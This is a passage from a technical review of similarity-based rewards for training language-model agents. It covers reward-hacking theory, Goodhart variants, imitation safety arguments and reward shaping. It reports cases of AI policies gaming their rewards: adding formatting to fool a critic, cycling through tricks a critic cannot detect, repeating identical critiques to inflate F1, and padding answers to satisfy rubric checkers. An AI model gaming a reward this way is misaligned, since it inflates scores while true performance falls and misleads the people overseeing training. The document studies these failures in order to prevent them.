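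GRACE's rewards were higher for every expert state than for any negative one in held-out BabyAI and Android examples. This is a weak test, because the BabyAI negatives came from a randomly initialised agent and the Android negatives came from other apps. A function that only recognised the clock app could pass the Android test.

The published timer reward reads the requested duration from the instruction, gives partial credit for each correct leading digit and gives 100 when the digits match. Anyone can read and correct these rules. For two BabyAI tasks, the researchers found rewards that omitted a requirement. One ignored the order in which the agent opened two doors. Another, for sorting coloured balls into rooms, checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them.

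### When the critic learns style

An expert's text usually differs from the policy's in length, layout and phrasing as well as correctness. If the expert always writes a heading before each step and the policy never does, a critic can tell their texts apart perfectly without checking the mathematics. The policy can then raise its reward by adding headings.

Fanconi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this, from a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. When they trained the critic only to distinguish the expert's solutions from the policy's, the model reached 31% accuracy, and the correlation between the critic's scores and correctness was only 0.18. Labelling the policy's solutions by their answers raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation to 0.47. Adding damaged expert solutions, which keep the expert's style but contain errors, raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54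 and reduced the correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. Accuracy stayed at 56%, so the large gain in training came from comparing answers.

Even with these precautions, the learned reward sometimes rose during training while the policy's accuracy didn't. The critic's accuracy isn't a reliable warning sign either, because it falls towards 50% both when the policy becomes as good as the expert and when the policy produces worse answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's.

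RARO guards against rewarding style mainly by showing the critic only final answers. A short mathematical answer leaves little room for style, and the critic is prompted to pick the correct answer rather than the one the expert wrote. The tournament results also suggest that the maths critic learned more than the expert's style, since both answers in each match came from the policy. But Cai and colleagues report no test of whether length or style affects the critic's choices. The lack of a test matters most for poems, which the critic reads in full and which have no correct answer to compare against.

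Without the replay buffer, the policy exploited the critic by cycling through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic declared everything a tie. The 1.5B model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT. A critic that answered without reasoning also ended up declaring only ties, and the model scored 35.9%.

GRACE's reward is readable code, so a reader can see when it relies on features that separate the expert from the learner, but readability doesn't prevent this shortcut. The published reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, subtracts points for large positive values of six numbered features, labeled "learner indicator" in a comment. Some of the function's features may measure things that matter for hopping, such as speed, but the search chose them because they separated the expert from the learner. The agent trained on this reward still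 performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Separating an expert's aims from an expert's errors

Better critics and more data can't resolve every ambiguity about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, under certain assumptions, researchers can narrow down the reward by watching the same expert act in sufficiently different environments, or act while giving different weight to future rewards. But this requires knowing how the expert chooses actions to pursue its aims.

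Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and bad habits. Suppose an expert always opens an unrelated page before searching. The expert may want only the search results and open the page out of bad habit, or may value the page itself. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so observing the expert can't show which is correct. More generally, for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

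Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The expert wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The expert gets a reward of 1 for exactly the action taken and 0 for any other, and maximises it.
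- The expert gets −1 for the action taken and 0 for any other, and always does the worst thing possible.

The proof uses the fact that any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A short program can turn that behaviour into any of these three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation available. A sensible explanation has to specify more, such as how strong each bias is, so it is probably longer. The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it. It does prove that reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

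The second explanation in the list is the reward for exact matches that researchers use to train screen agents. The demonstrations alone give no reason to reject it as an account of what the expert wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning aims from behaviour requires assumptions about which aims and errors are plausible. People infer each other's aims, so they presumably share such assumptions. The language-model systems also make assumptions. R-AIRL treats agreement with the expert's answer as a sign of good reasoning. RARO rewards the critic for picking the expert's answer even when the policy's is better. GRACE can use a language model to discard expert states that don't help with the task, which depends on how that model interprets the task.

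These assumptions fail when the expert is wrong, which was unlikely in the main experiments. Cai and colleagues removed the Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve, DeepMath comes with established answers, and the BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally. Everyday recordings are less reliable, as the errors in AndroidControl show. A critic trained on such recordings would also learn to reward the experts' common mistakes.

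## Is this the same failure as reward hacking in general?

A similarity reward is a proxy, and under the standard formal definition its failures count as reward hacking. Agents have exploited many other kinds of proxy reward. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A similarity reward differs from most proxies because, if the demonstration is correct, researchers already know a right action that earns the highest possible score.

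### Which proxies are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the totals that policy $\pi$ can expect under each reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

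$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The test does not require showing that training would move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Skalse and colleagues made it this strict because the path training takes is hard to predict. It does allow ties, so a proxy may score two policies equally when their true rewards differ, as long as it never ranks the worse one higher.

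The browser example, in which the expert clicked element 18, shows how similarity rewards do on this test.

| Action | True reward | Exact match | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `click(18)`, demonstrated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `press(Enter)`, valid | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| `click(19)`, invalid | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

Text overlap is hackable. An agent that switches from always pressing Enter to always clicking 19 raises its overlap from 0.19 to 0.89 but stops succeeding altogether. Exact match is not hackable if each policy always takes a single action, because it never scores a wrong action above a right one.

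But a language model assigns probabilities to actions, and exact match is hackable when policies can randomize over actions. For example, of Yang and colleagues' two policies, the one that matched the expert twice as often succeeded much less often.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If every mixture of actions is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. In the browser example, the directions for exact match and true success are 60 degrees apart. The angle between text overlap and true success is 113 degrees,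 so moving from an even mixture of the three actions in the direction that raises text overlap fastest lowers true success.

Restricting the choice of policies can avoid the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a theorem that every finite set of policies has some useful unhackable proxy. The correction excludes sets in which the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, since a reward can then only rise, fall or stay constant along that line. The theorem helps little with language models, because their probabilities can change by any amount and so their possible policies don't form a finite set.

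Skalse and colleagues also show how partial credit can score a worse result higher. A robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy gives one point per clean room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore earns more points than cleaning only the kitchen (two versus one), even though the owner values it less (2.5 versus 3). ToolRL's reward has the same fault when the credit for a matching city and date outweighs the credit lost for choosing the wrong tool.

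Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, including an outcome reward based on incomplete tests, so calling a reward hackable doesn't show how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best used to help train a policy, not to specify what it should do.

### Four ways for a proxy to lose touch with its goal

A more useful classification is by cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

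Regressional Goodhart happens when the measure is the goal plus a random error, because choosing the highest-scoring option also selects for an error that raises the score. When goal and error have the same normal distribution with mean zero, an option that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. SRL has a problem of this kind when eight attempts at a step differ only in trivial wording, and GRPO turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The wrong click doesn't fit this category well, because SequenceMatcher gives `click(19)` the same 0.89 every time, so the error isn't random and more samples wouldn't average it out.

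In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, when an agent leaves the expert's path, how well it matched the expert on recorded screens is a poor guide to what it will do on the next one. Text overlap can also fail this way even if the agent reaches no new state. Early in training, overlap distinguishes a patch to the right function from a patch to an unrelated file. Once all the attempts look like the expert's, the remaining differences may be a single digit or element number, and overlap is least reliable for differences that small.

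Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers that are better because they are more informative. Training a model to write longer answers then adds length without adding quality. Similarly, an expert's phrasing and correct answers both come from understanding the problem, and a model can copy the phrasing alone. Causal Goodhart best describes a critic that rewards headings, and the model that learned from shuffled solutions to write "Wait" when it had nothing to reconsider.

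Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. Most similarity training doesn't fit this category well, because the policy doesn't have to understand the score or have goals of its own. GRPO reinforces whatever scored well. The closest case is RARO, whose policy cycled through tricks that its critic could no longer detect, but its training set the two models against each other by design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this category out because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That judgement was about 2022 models and doesn't carry over to today's agents.

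Two of the failures of similarity rewards don't fit any of the four well, because neither requires the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. In one, the expert was wrong, so the proxy rewards a wrong action from the start. In the other, partial verifiability leads an exact-match reward to penalise a valid alternative.

The size of the possible error matters as well as its cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A text-overlap score between 0 and 1 can't differ from a pass-or-fail result by more than 1, which rules out the long tails that make the law more likely to hold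 in that analysis. The token rewards in on-policy distillation have no such limit. Even a bounded score can put two actions in the wrong order, though, which is enough to make GRPO favour the worse one.

### When copying perfectly is safe

When the expert acted correctly in a state, copying that action exactly is correct and earns the maximum score. If no other action scores as high, optimising the reward without limit in that state is harmless. Few other proxies guarantee this. The highest-scoring text under a learned reward model could be anything, including nonsense that exploits a fault in the model.

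In such a state, the danger arises before training reaches the maximum. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its text-overlap score and $t$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting policy maximises expected reward minus $1/t$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the browser example, let the starting policy be the first of Yang and colleagues' two, which clicks 18 with probability 0.2, presses Enter with 0.7 and clicks 19 with 0.1. The example then develops as follows.

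| Strength $t$ | Average overlap | Clicks 19 (%) | True success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 22 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 14 | 86 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 5 | 95 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1 | 99 |

At first, both clicks gain probability from Enter. Later, the demonstrated click beats the wrong one because it scores 1 and the wrong click scores 0.89. In this toy case, the worst policy comes from stopping early, when average overlap has already reached 0.90, whereas with most proxies researchers worry about optimising for too long.

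Another definition of reward hacking takes account of where optimisation ends. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the best policy under the proxy with a reference policy, usually the model before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it, a proxy $\tilde r$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $r$ if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

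where $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that maximises the proxy. Exact match isn't hackable under this definition in the browser example, because its best policy always clicks 18 and always succeeds.

The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's own behaviour. Under the starting policy above, the correlation with success is about 0.17 for exact match and about −0.44 for text overlap. Text overlap therefore doesn't qualify as a reasonable proxy, even though its maximum is in the right place.

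Maximizing the reward is safe only if no wrong action also earns the maximum. A matcher that gives full marks to "flights to London" when the expert typed "flights to Paris" breaks this condition, and so does a reward that ignores an extra call to delete a file. The policy must also be able to produce the demonstrated action. Otherwise, it will learn the closest match it can produce, even if that action is wrong.

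Outside the recorded states, there is no demonstrated action to copy and so no maximum. The reward can't correct the agent there, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Adding up scores over many steps or statements also removes the guarantee. One action can't score above 1, but an agent that loops through a high-scoring step may collect the same credit repeatedly, so the highest total may belong to behaviour that looks nothing like the demonstration.

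The last condition is that the expert is reliable. If a fifth of the demonstrated steps are wrong, as Yang and colleagues estimated for AndroidControl, a policy that copies them all is right on about 80% of those steps. Perfect copying would help a model that starts at 60% accuracy and harm one that starts at 90%. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the reward would be hackable only for the better model.

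### The case against mimicry

Years before these rewards came into use, Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* examined a simple proposal for safe AI, in which the system predicts what the user would do and does that. Its appeal is that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano's main objection is that a machine with different abilities can't copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may have quite different consequences.

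In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but the pile collapses in the other 5% of trials. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of resemblance, the robot copies the person best by failing every time.

The rewards already discussed bear this out:

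- With a reward for matching the person's behaviour in a randomly chosen trial, always failing matches 5% of the time and stacking slowly never matches.
- Reverse KL, which on-policy distillation minimises, is $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0, for the robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does.
- A critic that sees equal numbers of trials from the person and from the failing robot gives a collapse a probability of about 0.05 of coming from the person. It gives a slow success a probability of 0.

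A little variety in the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. If the person stacks the blocks slowly in 1% of trials and fails in 5%, the robot that minimises reverse KL keeps the same 1:5 ratio of slow stacks to failures, so it stacks the blocks only one time in six.

Small language models face a similar mismatch when they learn from much stronger ones. A reward for text overlap gives nearly full marks to `x = 12 - 5 = 8`, which matches the expert's line of algebra except for the wrong result. If the model could reach the right answer by a slower method in its own words, the same reward would discourage that method, just as rewarding resemblance discourages slow stacking.

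One reply is to choose a better measure of resemblance. Suppose the measure treats stacked and collapsed blocks as 1 apart and adds only 0.1 for the slower speed. The smallest average change that turns the robot's results into the person's is then about 0.15 if the robot always stacks slowly and 0.95 if it always fails, so always stacking slowly scores better. Rewards that give more weight to choosing the right tool than to the wording of its arguments apply the same idea. But whoever sets those weights has to know which differences matter, and for open-ended text this can be as hard as judging success.

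Another option is to change the demonstrations instead. If the person deliberately stacks slowly, the robot can copy a successful demonstration. This works only for methods that both the person and the robot can carry out, and it isn't possible with a fixed collection of recordings.

Christiano's fallback was to maximise a score, either for outcomes or for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considered this sensible but still wanted to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems. SRL and SWE-RL follow the second option, but they score resemblance to the expert's text rather than to what the expert intended.

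Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against a much more serious concern, that an advanced imitator might cause human extinction. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

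Cohen and Hutter rebut six opposing arguments, including one of Christiano's, but not his argument about the blocks. The two positions are compatible, since Cohen and Hutter consider learners that can imitate people closely, and Christiano's robot fails because it can't. Cohen and Hutter's defence covers models trained to predict human behaviour, so it doesn't automatically extend to models trained to maximise a similarity score, which can be high for text that no person would write.

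### Models that exploited the score

Rewarding a model for overlap with a human text has long produced writing that scores well but reads poorly. In 2017, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a model to summarise news articles, rewarding it for overlap with a reference summary, as measured by ROUGE. Training on this reward alone raised ROUGE scores, but human readers found the summaries less readable than those of a model trained in the ordinary way. Combining both kinds of training gave more readable summaries.

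*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can also exploit a comparison of meanings. The researchers trained models to criticise two responses and pick the better one. With only two options, a model can easily guess right. Even when strong models picked correctly, their critiques were flawed roughly 20% to 30% of the time. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer, using a separate language model to compare the arguments in the model's critique with those in the reviewer's.

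They first scored recall, the share of the human's arguments that also appear in the model's critique. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, recall was the most accurate of the measures they tried, agreeing with the labels 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison. Recall failed as a reward because the policy learned to write too many criticisms, so its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. If a human makes two points and the model makes ten that include both, recall is perfect despite the eight unwanted points.

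The researchers then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's arguments that the human also made. In the same example, precision is 20% and F1 is only 0.33. But with longer training, the policy began to repeat identical critiques. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes one of them plus one unrelated point. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5, just short of the reward, which required more than 0.5. If the model writes its matching point nine times and the comparison counts each copy, precision rises to 90% and F1 to 0.64, so the critique earns the reward without containing anything new.

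In these later stages, responses grew very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while the reward for picking the better response fell. The system added up credit over statements, so repetition could raise a response's score, and the maximum score no longer corresponded to the demonstration. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparison model to check for repetition first.

The similarity reward still helped after they fixed this. On all seven benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model trained with it beat a version trained only on correct picks. The paper gives the averages as 64.8% and 61.6%, but the seven scores it prints for the similarity-reward model average 63.4%, so the gain is probably closer to 1.9 points than to 3.2.

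Most of the training data had no human critiques, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the reward. If they left this predictor unchanged, it became less accurate during training as the policy's critiques diverged from those the predictor had learned from. Updating it continually kept it accurate. This is a fairly pure case of extremal Goodhart, and the remedy requires new comparisons with human critiques.

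### How much a reference answer helps

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Echo-N1* that a reference answer can make a learned reward harder to exploit. To train a model for empathetic conversation, they fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on pairs of better and worse replies. When the policy trained on WorldPM's raw scores, it began hacking the reward after about 3,000 samples. The reward shot up as the replies got longer, because the better replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer.

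The researchers then changed the reward to WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed, good reference reply. Hacking now began at about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly. Converting the probability to a win or loss also delayed hacking, but comparing replies with a reference didn't eliminate it.

This is useful evidence about references, though not directly about similarity rewards. Zhang and colleagues rewarded replies for beating the reference, which a policy can do without resembling it, and the reward does not peak at the reference. Switching to a probability also bounded a previously unbounded score, which could explain part of the delay. A single pair of training curves also does not show how much the onset of hacking varies between runs.

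Another of their experiments did reward resemblance, but to people in general rather than to one expert's reply. They trained two judges to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One read only the message, and the other also read the conversation. On ordinary test messages they were about equally accurate, at 90.8% and 89.5%. On examples chosen to fool judges, the message-only judge scored 90.6% and the other only 31.3%. Yet using the message-only judge as the reward caused severe hacking, because the policy learned to produce natural-sounding messages that ignored the logic of the conversation. Only the judge that read the conversation was usable as a reward, despite its much lower score on the hard examples.

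WorldPM similarly scored higher than their own empathy judge on a fixed set of comparisons, 98.0% against 93.3%, but was far easier to exploit. Together with the failure of recall as a reward for critiques, this is good reason not to rely on accuracy on stored examples when judging whether a reward is safe to optimise. Training produces new outputs and favours those the reward overrates.

### Curves that rise and then fall

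Researchers studying learned reward models have described a typical pattern, in which the proxy and true rewards rise together until the true reward turns down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this by treating a large "gold" reward model as the truth and training smaller proxies on its judgements. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score after reinforcement learning roughly follows

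$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls after that. Skalse and colleagues describe more abrupt cases, in which the true reward collapses suddenly while the proxy continues to climb.

The pattern persists with more structured rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models judged the same answers separately. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, checked answers during training, the score on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the HealthBench score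 was still rising when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked the criteria that the checker newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Many of the checkers' mistakes resemble those of similarity rewards, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or one that was on the right topic but made the wrong claim.

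Even with a better checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the criteria mostly rewarded including information.

For resemblance to an expert, the nearest equivalents are individual training runs: Yang and colleagues' screen agents trained without a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues' critiques, and teacher hacking in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments. In each case, resemblance kept rising after performance on the true goal had begun to fall. Rewarding resemblance can therefore make true performance rise and then fall, but none of these cases provides a formula for when the fall will start.

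The formula for reward models probably doesn't transfer directly. Its curve has a single peak, whereas in the browser example success falls first and then recovers as the policy gets closer to a correct demonstration. An agent that acts for itself also reaches unrecorded states, where no demonstration guides it back towards a correct action. A curve averaged over recorded and unrecorded states could take either shape, depending on how often the agent leaves the expert's path.

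## How can demonstrations guide training without redefining success?

When resemblance is the only reward, anything that looks like the expert's work counts as success. If researchers can check results for at least some tasks, they can instead define success as passing the check and use demonstrations to help the model get there. How safe this is depends on how they combine the check with the demonstrations.

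### Adding a similarity bonus

The simplest combination adds a bonus to the outcome reward:

$$R = S + w \sum_t c_t,$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $c_t$ is the resemblance to the expert at step $t$, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. In the browser example, text overlap is 0.89 for the wrong click and 0.19 for pressing Enter, a gap of 0.70. If Enter completes the task, it earns $1 + 0.19w$, while the wrong click earns $0.89w$. Success therefore pays better only if $0.70w < 1$, which means a weight below 1.43.

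Over a longer task, the bonuses add up. If a failing attempt leads by 0.70 at each of ten steps, the weight has to stay below 1/7, or 0.14. A weight that worked on short tasks can give failure the higher total reward on long ones. Averaging the bonus over the steps brings the limit back to 1.43. The limit also falls when the right approach is risky. If it succeeds only half the time, the limits are 0.71 for one step and 0.07 for ten.

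With GRPO, a safe weight ensures only that successes outrank failures in the same group. When every attempt fails, $S$ is 0 for all of them and only the bonus differs between attempts. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 affects training as much as a weight of 1. When every attempt succeeds, the bonus pushes the model away from valid solutions that differ from the expert's.

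Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common in software tasks. They consider these sums fragile because a score available at every step can outweigh a rare success, and they recommend counting the extra score only when an attempt has passed its check. With $R = S(1 + w\bar c)$, where $S$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure and $\bar c$ is the average resemblance, every failure gets 0 and every success gets at least 1, whatever the weight $w$. But this rule gives no signal when every attempt fails, which is when demonstrations were supposed to help. It is better suited to secondary aims, such as readable code.

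### Rewarding progress and taking it back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that doesn't change which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

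where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper use a simulated bicycle to illustrate the problem it solves. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Suppose every move gives a reward of $-1$ and every move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Going forward and back then gives $2 - 1 = 1$ each time, so the agent can collect reward forever. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, going forward gives 2 and going back gives $-4$. The round trip then gives $-2$, the same as without the bonus.

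The same cancellation happens over any attempt. Adding up the extra rewards for $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends on where the attempt started and not on what the agent did, so all policies keep their ranking.

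Suppose the agent has typed its query on a page with a potential of 0.4. The right action leads to a results page with a potential of 0.5. The wrong click leads to a page that looks more like the expert's recording and has a potential of 0.7. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping initially adds 0.3 for the wrong click and 0.1 for the right action. When the attempts end, it subtracts 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Including the reward of 1 for success, the totals are −0.4 for the wrong click and 0.6 for the right action. The difference is 1, the same as without shaping.

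The guarantee has several conditions:

- Training must keep the outcome reward and add the shaping reward to it.
- The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the total that the agent maximises.
- The potential must be 0 wherever an attempt can end. Otherwise, a failed attempt can keep credit for ending somewhere that looks right.
- If $\gamma = 1$, every attempt must eventually end.

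A wrong potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. The potential can also change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so researchers can improve it as they go. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the result to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, which suits language agents. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus preserves the best policy in general, although one may do so in a particular task.

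*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that turns a language model's feedback into rewards should use potential-based shaping or justify departing from it. Users of GRPO have a good justification, because GRPO normally gives each attempt one total reward, which makes this shaping ineffective. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every total. Subtracting the group's average then removes that term, so eight failed attempts would still tie.

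Shaping helps algorithms that estimate the value of individual states or actions. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess, which the outcome reward later corrects. Ordinary GRPO has no such estimates to initialize. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which proves the guarantee for systems that control language agents, sets the potential to zero in its experiments.

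### Resemblance as a first guess

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, used similarity to demonstrations as the potential. They scaled each measurement of the state to between 0 and 1 and defined

$$\Phi_D(s,a) = \max_{(s_d,\,a)} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s - s_d \rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where the maximum covers all demonstrated states $s_d$ in which the expert took the same action $a$, and $\sigma$ sets how far a demonstration's influence reaches. An action has a potential of 1 if the expert took it in exactly this state, and 0 if the expert never took it. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a state at distance 0.5 from the nearest match has a potential of about 0.54. Because this potential depends on the action too, an agent that receives it as a shaping reward has to add it back to its value estimates before comparing actions.

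The first test of the shaping method was Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With one 128-step demonstration, the agent learned much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even though 5% of the demonstrated moves were random. A classifier trained to copy the demonstrations came close to the best policy only when the demonstrations were very long. With the longest, it did better than shaping because it smoothed out the random moves, while shaping used every one of them.

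Brys and colleagues also tried a version of Super Mario Bros. with four demonstrators, whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. Even a single demonstration by the weakest player sped up learning, and the agents ended up about as good as those trained by other methods. The theory predicts this because a poor demonstration biases only the agent's initial estimates. In Mario, though, the agents used the potentials only as starting values, because adding the shaping reward too gave worse results. They also had to tune $\sigma$ for each task. In a follow-up, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) derived the shaping from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning and reported faster learning and better final results in a maze and a larger version of Mario.

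The guarantee depends on having a score that defines success, as both games do. Without an outcome reward, shaping gives every policy the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so all policies are equally good. A similarity reward that favours some policies on its own therefore can't be potential-based shaping. The guarantee doesn't cover SRL, SWE-RL or the rewards for matching a recorded click, because resemblance is their goal, and rewriting them as potentials would leave the model with nothing to learn.

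### Crediting each step of a success once

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (SCPO) also keeps the outcome reward but doesn't take back the bonus it adds. It addresses a weakness of rewarding only results. If an agent finds the right object and then puts it in the wrong place, training discourages the search as well as the mistake.

SCPO has no outside expert. Its reference is the longest successful attempt in the group. If step $v$ of a failed attempt matches reference step $j$ with similarity $M_{j,v}$, it earns

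$$r_v = \frac{\max(0,\, M_{j,v} - \lambda)}{1 - \lambda},$$

provided that the similarity reaches a threshold of 0.6 and that $j$ lies beyond every reference step already credited to that attempt. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.4$, a similarity of 0.7 earns 0.5 and an exact match earns 1.

SCPO builds on GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which gives each step two advantages. One comes from comparing the results of whole attempts, as in GRPO, and the other from comparing steps taken from the same state in different attempts. SCPO adds its credit, multiplied by a constant, only to the rewards used in the step comparison, so a failed attempt still counts as a failure in the comparison of whole attempts.

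The table shows success rates from tests of SCPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Model and test | GRPO (%) | GiGPO (%) | SCPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.7 | 93.7 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 77.5 |

SCPO beat GiGPO in every row, and with the smaller model its largest ALFWorld gains were on the tasks where GiGPO was weakest. But the GiGPO scores come from the GiGPO paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The 93.7% also appears to come from the best checkpoint of each run, and choosing the best of many evaluations favours lucky results.

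When the researchers allowed repeated credit for the same reference step, the smaller model's ALFWorld score fell to 90.1%. That fits the concern about looping, but SCPO's own score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. In a sample from early training, 74% of the credited steps were exact copies of steps in successful attempts, so much of the credit didn't require judging similarity.

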